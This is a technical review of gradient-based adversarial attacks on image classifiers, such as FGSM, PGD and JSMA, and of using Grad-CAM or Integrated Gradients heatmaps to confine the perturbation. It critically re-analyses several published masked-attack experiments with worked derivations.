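# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers guided by Grad-CAM heatmaps

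## Adversarial perturbations and class activation maps

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made GoogLeNet, then one of the best image classifiers, label it a gibbon. The pattern changed no value in the image by more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

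GoogLeNet is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over the picture and stacks the results in layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The network finally gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A class activation map traces one of those scores back to regions of the picture. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) does this for a wide range of networks and draws the result as a heatmap. Researchers built it to explain networks' decisions, and some have since used it to choose where to make adversarial changes.

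### Goals and access

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is added to an image $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, so that the model receives $x+\delta$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model picks the class the attacker chose beforehand. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used a finer scale in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, from merely lowering the model's confidence to making it assign one given image to one given class.

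An attack's success rate is the share of attacked images on which it reaches its goal, so the rate must be reported with that goal. With a thousand classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the 999 incorrect classes, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose. A 90% rate for an untargeted attack and a 60% rate for a targeted one therefore do not show which method is stronger.

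A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how fast an output changes with each input. A black-box attacker has neither. Papernot and colleagues listed several levels of partial knowledge. Some attackers can gather similar training data, some can submit images and see the outputs, and some have only a set of past inputs and outputs. Attackers without access often build the perturbation on a surrogate model, a stand-in they can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a different model. Grad-CAM needs internal gradients, so computing a heatmap requires white-box access or a surrogate. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) still sorts attacks by access, norm and goal.

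### Perturbation budgets

Without a limit on $\delta$ the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The perturbation budget sets the limit, and three measures of size are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders:

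| Budget | What it measures | One value changed by 0.5 | 100 values changed by 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest change to any value | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 | Summed absolute change | 0.5 | 5 |

An L∞ limit does not restrict how many pixels an attack changes. An attack that changes a fifth of the image can have the same L∞ size as one that changes all of it, but very different L1 and L2 sizes, so "equal budget" is an incomplete description unless the norm is specified. These norms also only approximate what a viewer would notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used L∞ in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left fuller measures of perceptual similarity to later research.

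### One gradient step, and many

Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda with the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the true label, and $J$ for the loss, a measure of the model's error that training minimizes. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one slope per pixel value, and the sign function reduces each slope to $+1$, $-1$ or 0. Every pixel value with a nonzero slope therefore moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

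Throwing away the size of the slopes looks wasteful, but it is the right choice under an L∞ limit. For a small change the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

$$J(x+\delta)\approx J(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i,\qquad g=\nabla_x J.$$

If no $|\delta_i|$ may exceed $\epsilon$, each term in the sum is largest at $\delta_i=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, and the loss rises by about $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Every pixel adds to that total, so under this limit a mask can only reduce the first-order gain.

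Tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score raises it by $\epsilon mn$. If $\epsilon$ and $m$ are both 0.01, the score rises by 1 with 10,000 inputs and by 15 with 150,000, roughly the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image, even though the perturbation has the same L∞ size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for this reasoning to apply to them too. For logistic regression, which is linear, FGSM finds the exact worst case, and it raised the error rate of their model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon=0.25$. That is a large $\epsilon$, but they pointed out that the digit images are nearly black and white and that people still read them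 easily.

Early results with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) set the pattern for later work. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a maxout network (an early neural-network design) misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Adversarial training, which mixes such images into the training data, cut the error rate to 17.9%. Perturbations transferred from the ordinary network gave the adversarially trained one a slightly higher error rate, 19.6%, so a single step along a model's own gradient evidently does not always find the most damaging perturbation.

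FGSM needs only small changes to work in other settings. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the signed gradient (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Under an L2 limit, the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 norm, which preserves the relative sizes of its components. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) credits this version to Miyato and colleagues. In practice, the attacker also clips the result to valid pixel values (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

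FGSM trades quality for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that nobody designed it to find the smallest successful change, and describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues that takes several smaller, clipped steps. Mądry and colleagues put the repeated version on a general footing as Projected Gradient Descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

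Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal S$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. For L∞, the projection clips each pixel. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with $\epsilon=8$ and $\alpha=2$. If its slope stays positive, it moves to 102, 104, 106, 108, then 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the slope turns negative after three steps, the pixel moves from 106 back to 104, whereas FGSM would have moved it straight to 108.

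Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attack using only loss gradients would not do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from experiments on small images, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. They also found successful perturbations that ran partly against the gradient at the original image, so even the pixel gradient can guide an attack only locally.

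### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises, works on networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps $A^k$, the network averages each map over its $Z$ positions, and the logit $z_c$ for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the averages. Swapping the order of the sums gives

$$z_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

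The bracket holds one number for each position, and this grid of numbers is the map. It splits the score exactly into contributions from each position. But a network without this ending must be rebuilt and retrained. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that on ImageNet, the rebuilt VGG-16 (a standard CNN) had a classification error of 33.40%, against 30.38% for the original.

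Selvaraju and colleagues avoided the retraining by using gradients to obtain the weights. Their method first measures how the class logit responds to every entry of a feature map, and averages those slopes into one channel weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

In a CAM network every slope for channel $k$ equals $w_k^c/Z$, so the average recovers CAM's weight up to the constant $1/Z$. In other networks the slopes differ from place to place and the average is an approximation. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

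$$L^c=\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the error in locating objects on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

The map has the same resolution as the convolutional layer it came from. For VGG-16, this is 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, enlarges the map to the size of the image but adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that this coarseness was why their maps failed to pick out thin bicycles.

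Finally, the paper treats normalisation as a display matter and gives no formula for it. A common choice is to divide the heatmap by its largest value, which makes the peak 1 whether the image contains strong or faint evidence for the class. A threshold of 0.4 then selects points with at least 40% of that image's maximum, regardless of how strong the evidence was.

### A worked example

Take two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, with these slopes of the class logit:

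$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix};\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging each grid of slopes gives channel weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum and the ReLU then give

$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

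Dividing by the maximum leaves 1 and 0.5 in the top row and zeros below. A threshold of 0.4 keeps the whole top row, while 0.6 would keep only the top-left cell. Enlarging the map before applying the threshold blurs the border, because interpolation fills in values between the cell centres. Moving down from the centre of the top-left cell, the heat stays above 0.4 for 60% of the way to the centre of the cell below, compared with only 20% from the top-right cell. The mask's edge therefore depends on both the interpolation and the network.

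### Two gradients that measure different things

Grad-CAM uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients, to locate the evidence for a class. FGSM uses it to compute which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. The heatmap therefore doesn't show the attack direction, even in blurred form.

In the example, the heatmap values don't match the logit's sensitivity. The top-left cell is the hottest in the map, yet both slopes there are zero, so a slight change to either feature map at that cell doesn't change the logit. The cell below it is cold, but its slope in the second feature map is −1, so raising that entry by 0.1 lowers the logit by 0.1. A mask that confines the perturbation to the top row therefore excludes the most sensitive cell in the grid. The numbers are contrived, but the Grad-CAM formula allows them because its averaging step discards where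 the slopes were large, and the heatmap gets its shape from the activations.

Real pixels blur the picture further, because filters overlap and a pixel under one cell also feeds its neighbours. The outputs under study differ too. Grad-CAM follows one logit. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the pixel gradient mixes all of them:

$$\nabla_xJ=\sum_c\big(p_c-\mathbf 1[c=y]\big)\nabla_xz_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. A pixel can matter to an attack because it strengthens a rival class, even if it contributes nothing to the heatmap of the true one. An input-gradient map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects a logit or the loss, is closer to what the attacker needs. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) accordingly computes input-gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps separately.

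Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. Grad-CAM maps for the animal classes still located the dog and the cat, which they interpreted as robustness to adversarial noise. Later work qualifies that interpretation. *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (2022) applied FGSM to face classifiers and found that the highlighted region shifted consistently across all the attacked models. Neither result establishes that a heatmap reliably shows how an attack changed the prediction.

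*CAMERAS* (2021), which proposes a sharper kind of activation map, takes the opposing view that attacks and saliency maps have the same objective, since both depend on finding the pixels that matter most to a prediction. In one of its experiments, confining a PGD attack to the map's important regions, at an L∞ limit of 12/255, made the perturbation much harder to see without lowering the fooling rate. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) likewise measured how much perturbations overlap with the hottest part of a CAM map and concluded that the map helps to explain their effect. Such overlap is plausible because the object often contains both the evidence for a prediction and the pixels to which the network is sensitive, but its extent is unclear. When Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and recorded the change in score, the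 rank correlation with Grad-CAM was 0.254. This was higher than for the methods they compared it with, but still weak, and even a perfect correlation would not show in which direction to change any pixel.

### JSMA and the three uses of a map

The idea of steering an attack with a saliency map is older than Grad-CAM. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) traces it to the attack of Papernot and colleagues, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). The Jacobian is the full table of slopes, one for every pair of input pixel and output class. For a target class $t$ and network outputs $F_j$, JSMA scores pixel $i$ as

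$$S_i=\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Bigg|\sum_{j\ne t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Bigg|,$$

and sets the score to zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the others. The attack changes the best-scoring pixel, recomputes the table and repeats.

JSMA's general algorithm picks single pixels, as descriptions of it often say, but the experiments changed pixels in pairs because too few single pixels passed the test. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the rest, and another has slopes of −0.5 and −6. Each fails alone, but the pair passes because their combined slopes are 4.5 and −5.9.

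On MNIST, JSMA was allowed to change at most 14.5% of the pixels in an image, and it reached the chosen class in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. JSMA set each of these pixels to full brightness, so its budget limits the number of changed pixels rather than any of the three norms above. Darkening pixels instead succeeded only 64.7% of the time. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) later added an untargeted version. Computing a full Jacobian can require a lot of computation, which *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* considers a largely overlooked problem.

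JSMA computes its map from derivatives with respect to the input pixels, so the map also gives the direction in which to change each pixel. An attack guided by Grad-CAM still needs the loss gradient or some other search to find that direction. Below, $H$ is the enlarged, normalised heatmap and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The heatmap can enter the attack in three ways.

- **Hard mask.** The attacker sets $M_i=1$ where $H_i$ reaches a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and applies $x+M\odot\delta$. Lunga and Sreehari (2024), in *Undermining Image and Text Classification Algorithms Using Adversarial Attacks*, did this to a face classifier with a threshold of 0.4. With PGD the timing counts: a mask applied at every step lets the search adapt to the permitted pixels, whereas a mask applied at the end deletes changes that the other pixels may have relied on.
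- **Soft mask.** The attacker scales the change by weights between 0 and 1, for instance $x+H\odot\delta$. Warm areas change a little and hot areas change more. Unless the attacker rescales the result, the total change shrinks along with the weights.
- **Preference in the objective.** No pixel is off limits, but changes in cold areas carry a price. One form is to maximise $J(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\sum_i(1-H_i)\delta_i^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the price. A sufficiently useful pixel outside the hot region can still change. The objective can also include the heatmap of the *altered* image, so that the attack moves the heat, or holds it in place, while it changes the label.

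## A Grad-CAM mask with FGSM on a face classifier

Lunga and Sreehari tried the hard mask, the simplest of these three uses, on photographs of faces. Their study came from a 2023 internship programme at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and mostly concerns financial-fraud detectors. The face experiment is short and easy to follow, but it lacks the comparisons needed to show whether the heatmap helped.

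### The experiment

The Olivetti dataset contains 400 face images of 64 × 64 pixels, ten for each of 40 people. Each person's images differ in lighting, angle and expression. Lunga and Sreehari set aside the first two images of each person for testing and trained a small CNN on the other 320. The network correctly identified 79 of the 80 test faces (98.75%).

For each test face, the attack made the mask by thresholding the Grad-CAM heatmap at 0.4 and used a wrong person as the target. It then ran 500 steps of gradient descent that lowered the probability of the true person and raised that of the target. Accuracy fell to 68%. In the printed examples, the network misidentified person 16 as person 2, person 22 as person 26 and person 35 as person 7.

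The 68% must be rounded, since 54 correct answers out of 80 faces is 67.5% and 55 is 68.75%. The attack therefore reduced the number of correct answers by 24 or 25. The sampling error on 80 images is about 10 percentage points either way, even assuming that photographs of the same person are independent.

The figure is also an accuracy, which any misidentification lowers, so it doesn't show how often the targeted attack succeeded. Lunga and Sreehari don't report how often the network identified a face as the chosen person, but it could have done so for at most 26 of the 80 faces.

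They call the attack FGSM and say they chose it because it needs little computation, but FGSM takes one gradient step and they took 500. The procedure looks more like PGD, but they state no $\epsilon$ or projection, so the size of the perturbation is unknown. They also leave out the step size, the rule for choosing targets and the area of the masks. The mask area matters for a localised attack because a threshold of 0.4 could keep a small patch around the eyes or most of the face.

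The effect is modest for a white-box attack of this length. After 500 steps, the attack had still failed on about two thirds of the faces, even though the network had no defence. The perturbation budget may have been tiny, the mask may have excluded the pixels that mattered, or the chosen targets may have been hard to reach. The published numbers aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

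Lunga and Sreehari present the network as a simulation of a real biometric system, but face-matching systems usually work differently. They turn each of two photographs into a list of numbers and accept them as the same person if the lists are similar enough, often measured by the cosine of the angle between them. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* divides attacks on these systems into obfuscation, where the attacker avoids being recognised, and impersonation, where the attacker passes for somebody else. The Olivetti network has to give every photograph one of 40 names, with no similarity threshold and no way to reject a stranger, so its mistakes don't show whether a matcher would accept person 16 as person 2.

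Their conclusion that image classifiers may be more vulnerable than the fraud detectors is weaker still. They base it on a 30% drop in accuracy for the face classifier against 20% for the fraud detectors, but in their own table the accuracy of one fraud detector, a random forest, falls 32 points, from 94.175% to 62.11%, slightly more than the face classifier's. The two attacks were also too different for the drops to be comparable.

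### What a full-image control would show

The experiment needed at least two controls. An attack on the whole image, with the same $\epsilon$ and number of steps, would have shown how much the mask reduces the attack's success. A randomly placed mask of equal area would have shown whether the area highlighted by the heatmap is a better target than a random one. An inverted map, which permits changes only where the heatmap values are low, would have tested this more strictly.

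The outcome of the full-image control is predictable to a large extent. As shown earlier, FGSM on the whole image raises the loss by about $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the slope at pixel $i$. A mask $M$ keeps only the terms inside it, so the attack gives up

$$\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|-\epsilon\sum_{i\in M}|g_i|=\epsilon\sum_{i\notin M}|g_i|\;\ge\;0.$$

At equal $\epsilon$, a masked step can't do better than the full step, however good the Grad-CAM map is, and it matches the full step only if the gradient is zero everywhere outside the mask.

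For a four-pixel image with $g=(4,3,1,1)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the full signed step gains $0.1\times9=0.9$. Restricting the step to the first two pixels with a mask gains 0.7, and restricting it to the last two gains 0.2. The mask's placement therefore matters a great deal, but both masks gain less than the full step.

The masked steps are also shorter. The full step has an L2 length of 0.2, and a step on two pixels has a length of 0.141. If the attacker may use the full length of 0.2 on two pixels, each can move by 0.141 instead of 0.1. The mask on the first two pixels then gains 0.99, which is more than full FGSM gains. But full FGSM is a weak baseline under an L2 limit, because the best step there is proportional to the gradient. With length 0.2, that step changes all four pixels and gains $0.2\times\sqrt{27}=1.04$.

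The same calculation for all three budgets gives these first-order gains:

| Budget held equal | Signed step, all pixels | Signed step, first two | Signed step, last two | Best step without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| L2 = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| L1 = 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

Whether the good mask improves on FGSM therefore depends on which norm is used to give both attacks the same budget. The mask does worse than FGSM under L∞, slightly better under L2 and much better under L1. Under L1, the best step puts the whole change into the first pixel. Under L2, a mask can be too small, since changing the first pixel alone would gain only 0.8.

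These results generalise. Suppose a mask keeps $k$ of $n$ pixels, and those pixels hold a share $s$ of the total $\sum_i|g_i|$. At equal L2 length the attacker can raise $\epsilon$ by a factor of $\sqrt{n/k}$, so the masked signed step beats the full signed step only if

$$s>\sqrt{k/n}.$$

To beat an unmasked attack of equal L2 size, a mask over 40% of the image must hold more than 63% of the total slope. At equal L1 size, it needs only more than 40%. In the example, half of the pixels hold 78% of the slope, which is enough under L2 because the threshold is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 71%.

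The last column of the table comes from a general result in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). To first order, the best perturbation of size $\epsilon$ in the norm $L_p$ raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. This is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes for L∞, their Euclidean length for L2, and the largest of them for L1. Removing entries from $g$ never increases any of these values.

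The best full-image attack is at least as strong as the best masked attack under any of these budgets, because an attacker without a mask can use every perturbation that a masked attacker can. This doesn't depend on the linear approximation. When a mask appears to help at equal budget, it has made up for a weakness in the search, such as using the sign of the gradient under an L2 limit.

Grad-CAM also doesn't select for a high share $s$, since its values don't measure the slopes of the loss. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), which uses Grad-CAM to illustrate targeted attacks, states this reservation explicitly and treats the maps as a qualitative aid. It also notes that a map for the target class can highlight regions after a failed attack, because some regions support that class but not enough for the classifier to predict it. A mask made from such a map may still cover many pixels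 where the loss is steep, but that has to be measured.

### Curvature and repeated steps

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that FGSM finds the best L∞ perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted range. In a real network, the gradient changes as the pixel values change. The error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's L2 length, so at equal $\epsilon$ it is larger for the full step than for a masked one.

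This can reverse the result. In the four-pixel example, suppose the true change in loss contains an extra term, $-10(\delta_3+\delta_4)^2$, which lowers the loss when the last two pixels move together. Full FGSM moves each by 0.1, so the extra term subtracts 0.4 and leaves a gain of 0.5. FGSM masked to the first two pixels still gains 0.7. It now beats full FGSM at equal $\epsilon$, but only because full FGSM's single step from the original image overshot. PGD recomputes the slopes after each step. With small enough steps, it would stop moving the last two pixels once their changes added up to 0.05, for a total gain of about 0.725.

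Overshooting can be extreme. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy on FGSM images jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so the linear approximation had been quite accurate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also warn that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, but in their experiments the first-order term was larger.

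With 500 steps, as in the Olivetti experiment, the term-by-term comparison no longer applies. The masked and full attacks soon reach different images and compute different gradients there, so the sums at step 200 have no common $g$. The full attack can still produce any perturbation the masked attack can, but PGD isn't guaranteed to find the best one, so the masked attack may do better on a particular image.

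A masked attack can also raise the loss much less than a full-image attack and still fool as many images, if the full-image attack pushes every image well past the decision boundary. This may be why the masked PGD attack in *CAMERAS* kept its fooling rate. Lunga and Sreehari's attack was far from fooling every image, so a full-image attack with their settings would probably have brought accuracy below 68%, although this isn't guaranteed for an attack with many steps.

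### Regions chosen without a heatmap

The effect a random mask would have had is easier to estimate, using *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023). A random choice of $k$ out of $n$ input values holds, on average, a share $k/n$ of the total slope. Under an L∞ limit, a random mask at $\epsilon$ should therefore behave like a full attack at $\epsilon k/n$. Under an L2 limit, the effect depends on the average of the *squared* slopes, and the equivalent full attack has a budget of $\epsilon\sqrt{k/n}$.

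They tested this with 16-step PGD on a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a new random set of input values for each. Plotted against the rescaled budget, the success curves for different values of $k$ almost coincided, as they did for smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula, derived for a linear classifier, therefore predicted the success of a many-step attack fairly well, which is somewhat reassuring given the problems with curvature.

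Godfrey and colleagues found that success dropped substantially only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the input values. They counted every wrong answer as a success, including images the network misclassified before the attack. So if the Olivetti masks were large and the budget was generous, randomly placed masks could well have reduced accuracy by a similar amount. But their experiment changed scattered values, and a connected patch on a face may behave differently. They also found that PGD with some standard step sizes never used up its budget, so a fair control needs a step size that lets both attacks reach the limit.

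Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, used a single connected mask at the center of each image, regardless of the image's content. They attacked InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, with 50 images from nine classes. As they shrank the mask from the full image to its smallest setting, which they label 0.25, the success rate fell from 76% to 22% for FGSM and from 100% to 36% for PGD.

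They describe 0.25 as the fraction of pixels that the attack may change, but their other results don't fit that. At a fixed $\epsilon$, FGSM moves every permitted pixel by the same amount, so the mean change should shrink in proportion to the area. For the settings 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, it shrank by 43.37%, 74.47% and 93.71%. The fractions that remained almost exactly match the squares of the settings, which suggests that the settings are the side lengths of the central region relative to the image. The masks would then cover about 56%, 25% and 6% of the pixels. If so, FGSM still succeeded 60% of the time when it could change a quarter of the pixels, and its success rate fell to 22% when it could change about 6%, which broadly agrees with the results for random pixels.

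The FGSM and PGD success rates aren't comparable, because Reddy and Gujral count an FGSM attack as successful if it at least halves the network's confidence in its prediction, but a PGD attack only if it changes the label. The PGD budgets also don't seem to have been equal. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and steps of 0.01, the range between the most negative and the most positive change can at most double after the first step, but they report that it grew by 289% with the smallest mask.

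In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) compared perturbations limited to a central square, the outer frame or randomly scattered pixels. The study's strength is that it matched these regions in area, at about 17%, 28% or 45% of an ImageNet image. The attack repeated small signed steps for up to 250 iterations, with no cap on the total size of the perturbation. They started from adversarial images that fooled both the source network and a second network, then measured the size of the masked perturbations that still transferred.

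For perturbations built on VGG-16 and tested on AlexNet, an older CNN, the unmasked attack had a mean L2 length of 6.91 and a largest pixel change of 0.07. With 17% of the pixels, the figures were as follows:

| Region | Mean L2 length | Mean L∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 6.91 | 0.07 |
| Central square | 4.01 | 0.10 |
| Random pixels | 5.20 | 0.13 |
| Outer frame | 6.07 | 0.16 |

The central square, where the object in an ImageNet photograph often is, did better than random pixels and the frame on both measures, so placement clearly mattered. Compared with the unmasked attack, the square did better on L2 but worse on L∞, as the good mask did in the four-pixel example.

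The other rows fit the theory less well. A linear model predicts that random pixels should need a greater L2 length than the whole image, but here they needed less, and so did even the frame. Perturbations built on AlexNet and tested on VGG-16 did follow the expected order, with L2 lengths of 7.35 without a mask, 8.11 for random pixels and 9.86 for the frame. Selection may explain part of the discrepancy, because Ozbulak and colleagues averaged only over masked perturbations that still transferred, about 76% of the total, and images that needed large changes may have dropped out. None of their regions came from a heatmap, so their results support placing changes near the object but don't show that Grad-CAM is needed to do it.

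### Regions chosen by Integrated Gradients

*DDSA* (Dual-Domain Strategic Attack; Hu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of the first-order argument. It proposes a way to test the robustness of systems that process long streams of images. A trigger first selects which images to attack, based on the importance of the predicted class and the network's certainty. A saliency map then selects which pixels to change.

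The map comes from Integrated Gradients, a different method from Grad-CAM. It starts from a blank image $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and adds up the slopes of the class output $F$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

The result has one score for every input value, so it avoids Grad-CAM's coarse grid. The scores are not the slope of the loss at $x$, since a pixel that equals its counterpart in the blank image scores zero even if the network is very sensitive to it.

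Hu and colleagues set a threshold on the Grad-CAM map and apply the signed step only to the pixels above it. With FGSM, this is the masked step from the derivation, and it shouldn't beat the unmasked step at a fixed $\epsilon$. They attacked ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), lowering the coverage from 100% to 40%. The number after PGD is the number of steps.

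| Coverage | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD-10 | CIFAR-10, PGD-60 | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD-10 | Fashion-MNIST, PGD-60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.36% | 98.77% | 99.87% | 78.52% | 86.93% | 89.11% |
| 90% | 84.01% | 98.63% | 99.86% | 78.42% | 86.11% | 88.50% |
| 80% | 83.21% | 98.29% | 99.77% | 78.36% | 85.42% | 87.88% |
| 60% | 80.88% | 96.82% | 99.51% | 78.14% | 83.53% | 85.89% |
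| 40% | 76.06% | 93.96% | 98.64% | 76.25% | 81.36% | 83.11% |

In Hu and colleagues' tests, every reduction in coverage lowered the success rate of every attack, including the 20-step and 40-step ones. The losses were small, however. FGSM's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell by 8.3 points when the mask left 60% of the image untouched, which also cut the summed change by 60% and its L2 length by about 37%. Someone who cares about the total amount of change could reasonably call that a good trade. But Hu and colleagues don't compare the masked attack with a weaker full-image attack, such as FGSM at $0.63\epsilon$, which would have the same L2 length as the 40% mask.

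With the mask, PGD-60's success rate fell only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, which the researchers take as evidence that iterative attacks tolerate masks particularly well. The Fashion-MNIST results suggest the opposite, since PGD-60 lost 6 points there and FGSM lost 2.3. The most likely reason is that unmasked PGD-60 fooled nearly every CIFAR-10 image and had strength to spare, while on Fashion-MNIST it started at 89%. The Olivetti attack still looks weak by comparison. It succeeded on roughly one face in three after 500 steps, while masked PGD-60 reached 98.64% on CIFAR-10 after 60 steps on 40% of the pixels. But the Olivetti attack was targeted and its budget is unknown, so the heatmap alone can't explain the difference.

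Hu and colleagues don't define success. Their formula raises the loss of the true label, so a success is presumably any wrong label, but they don't say whether they excluded images that the network misclassified before the attack. They also don't report the clean accuracy or $\epsilon$. If the success rates include the original mistakes, every rate is somewhat too high, and the drop caused by the mask is a larger share of the attack's real effect than it seems.

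The coverage results also come from fewer datasets than the paper lists. CIFAR-100 appears only in the simulation of an image stream, and the larger photographs of VOC2012 appear only in an illustration of the network mistaking a train for a person. The coverage results all come from one kind of network and from images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. The paper separately claims that changing 30% of the area is enough for 95% success. This can't hold on Fashion-MNIST, where no attack in the table reached 95% even when it could change the whole image. On CIFAR-10 it would need more than ten steps of PGD, because the success rate of PGD-10 had already fallen to 93.96% at 40% coverage.

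In the stream simulation, the full framework did far better than attacking every image, scoring 353 against −2,535.5 for FGSM on CIFAR-100. The score rewards successful attacks on important classes and penalises failed attacks and attacks on unimportant classes, with no term for the number of pixels changed. Since the mask lowers success in all the coverage tests, the improvement must come from the trigger, which skips unimportant images. Most of the 80–97% reduction in time must also come from the trigger, because a masked attack still has to compute a gradient for the image, and Integrated Gradients adds further gradient computations.

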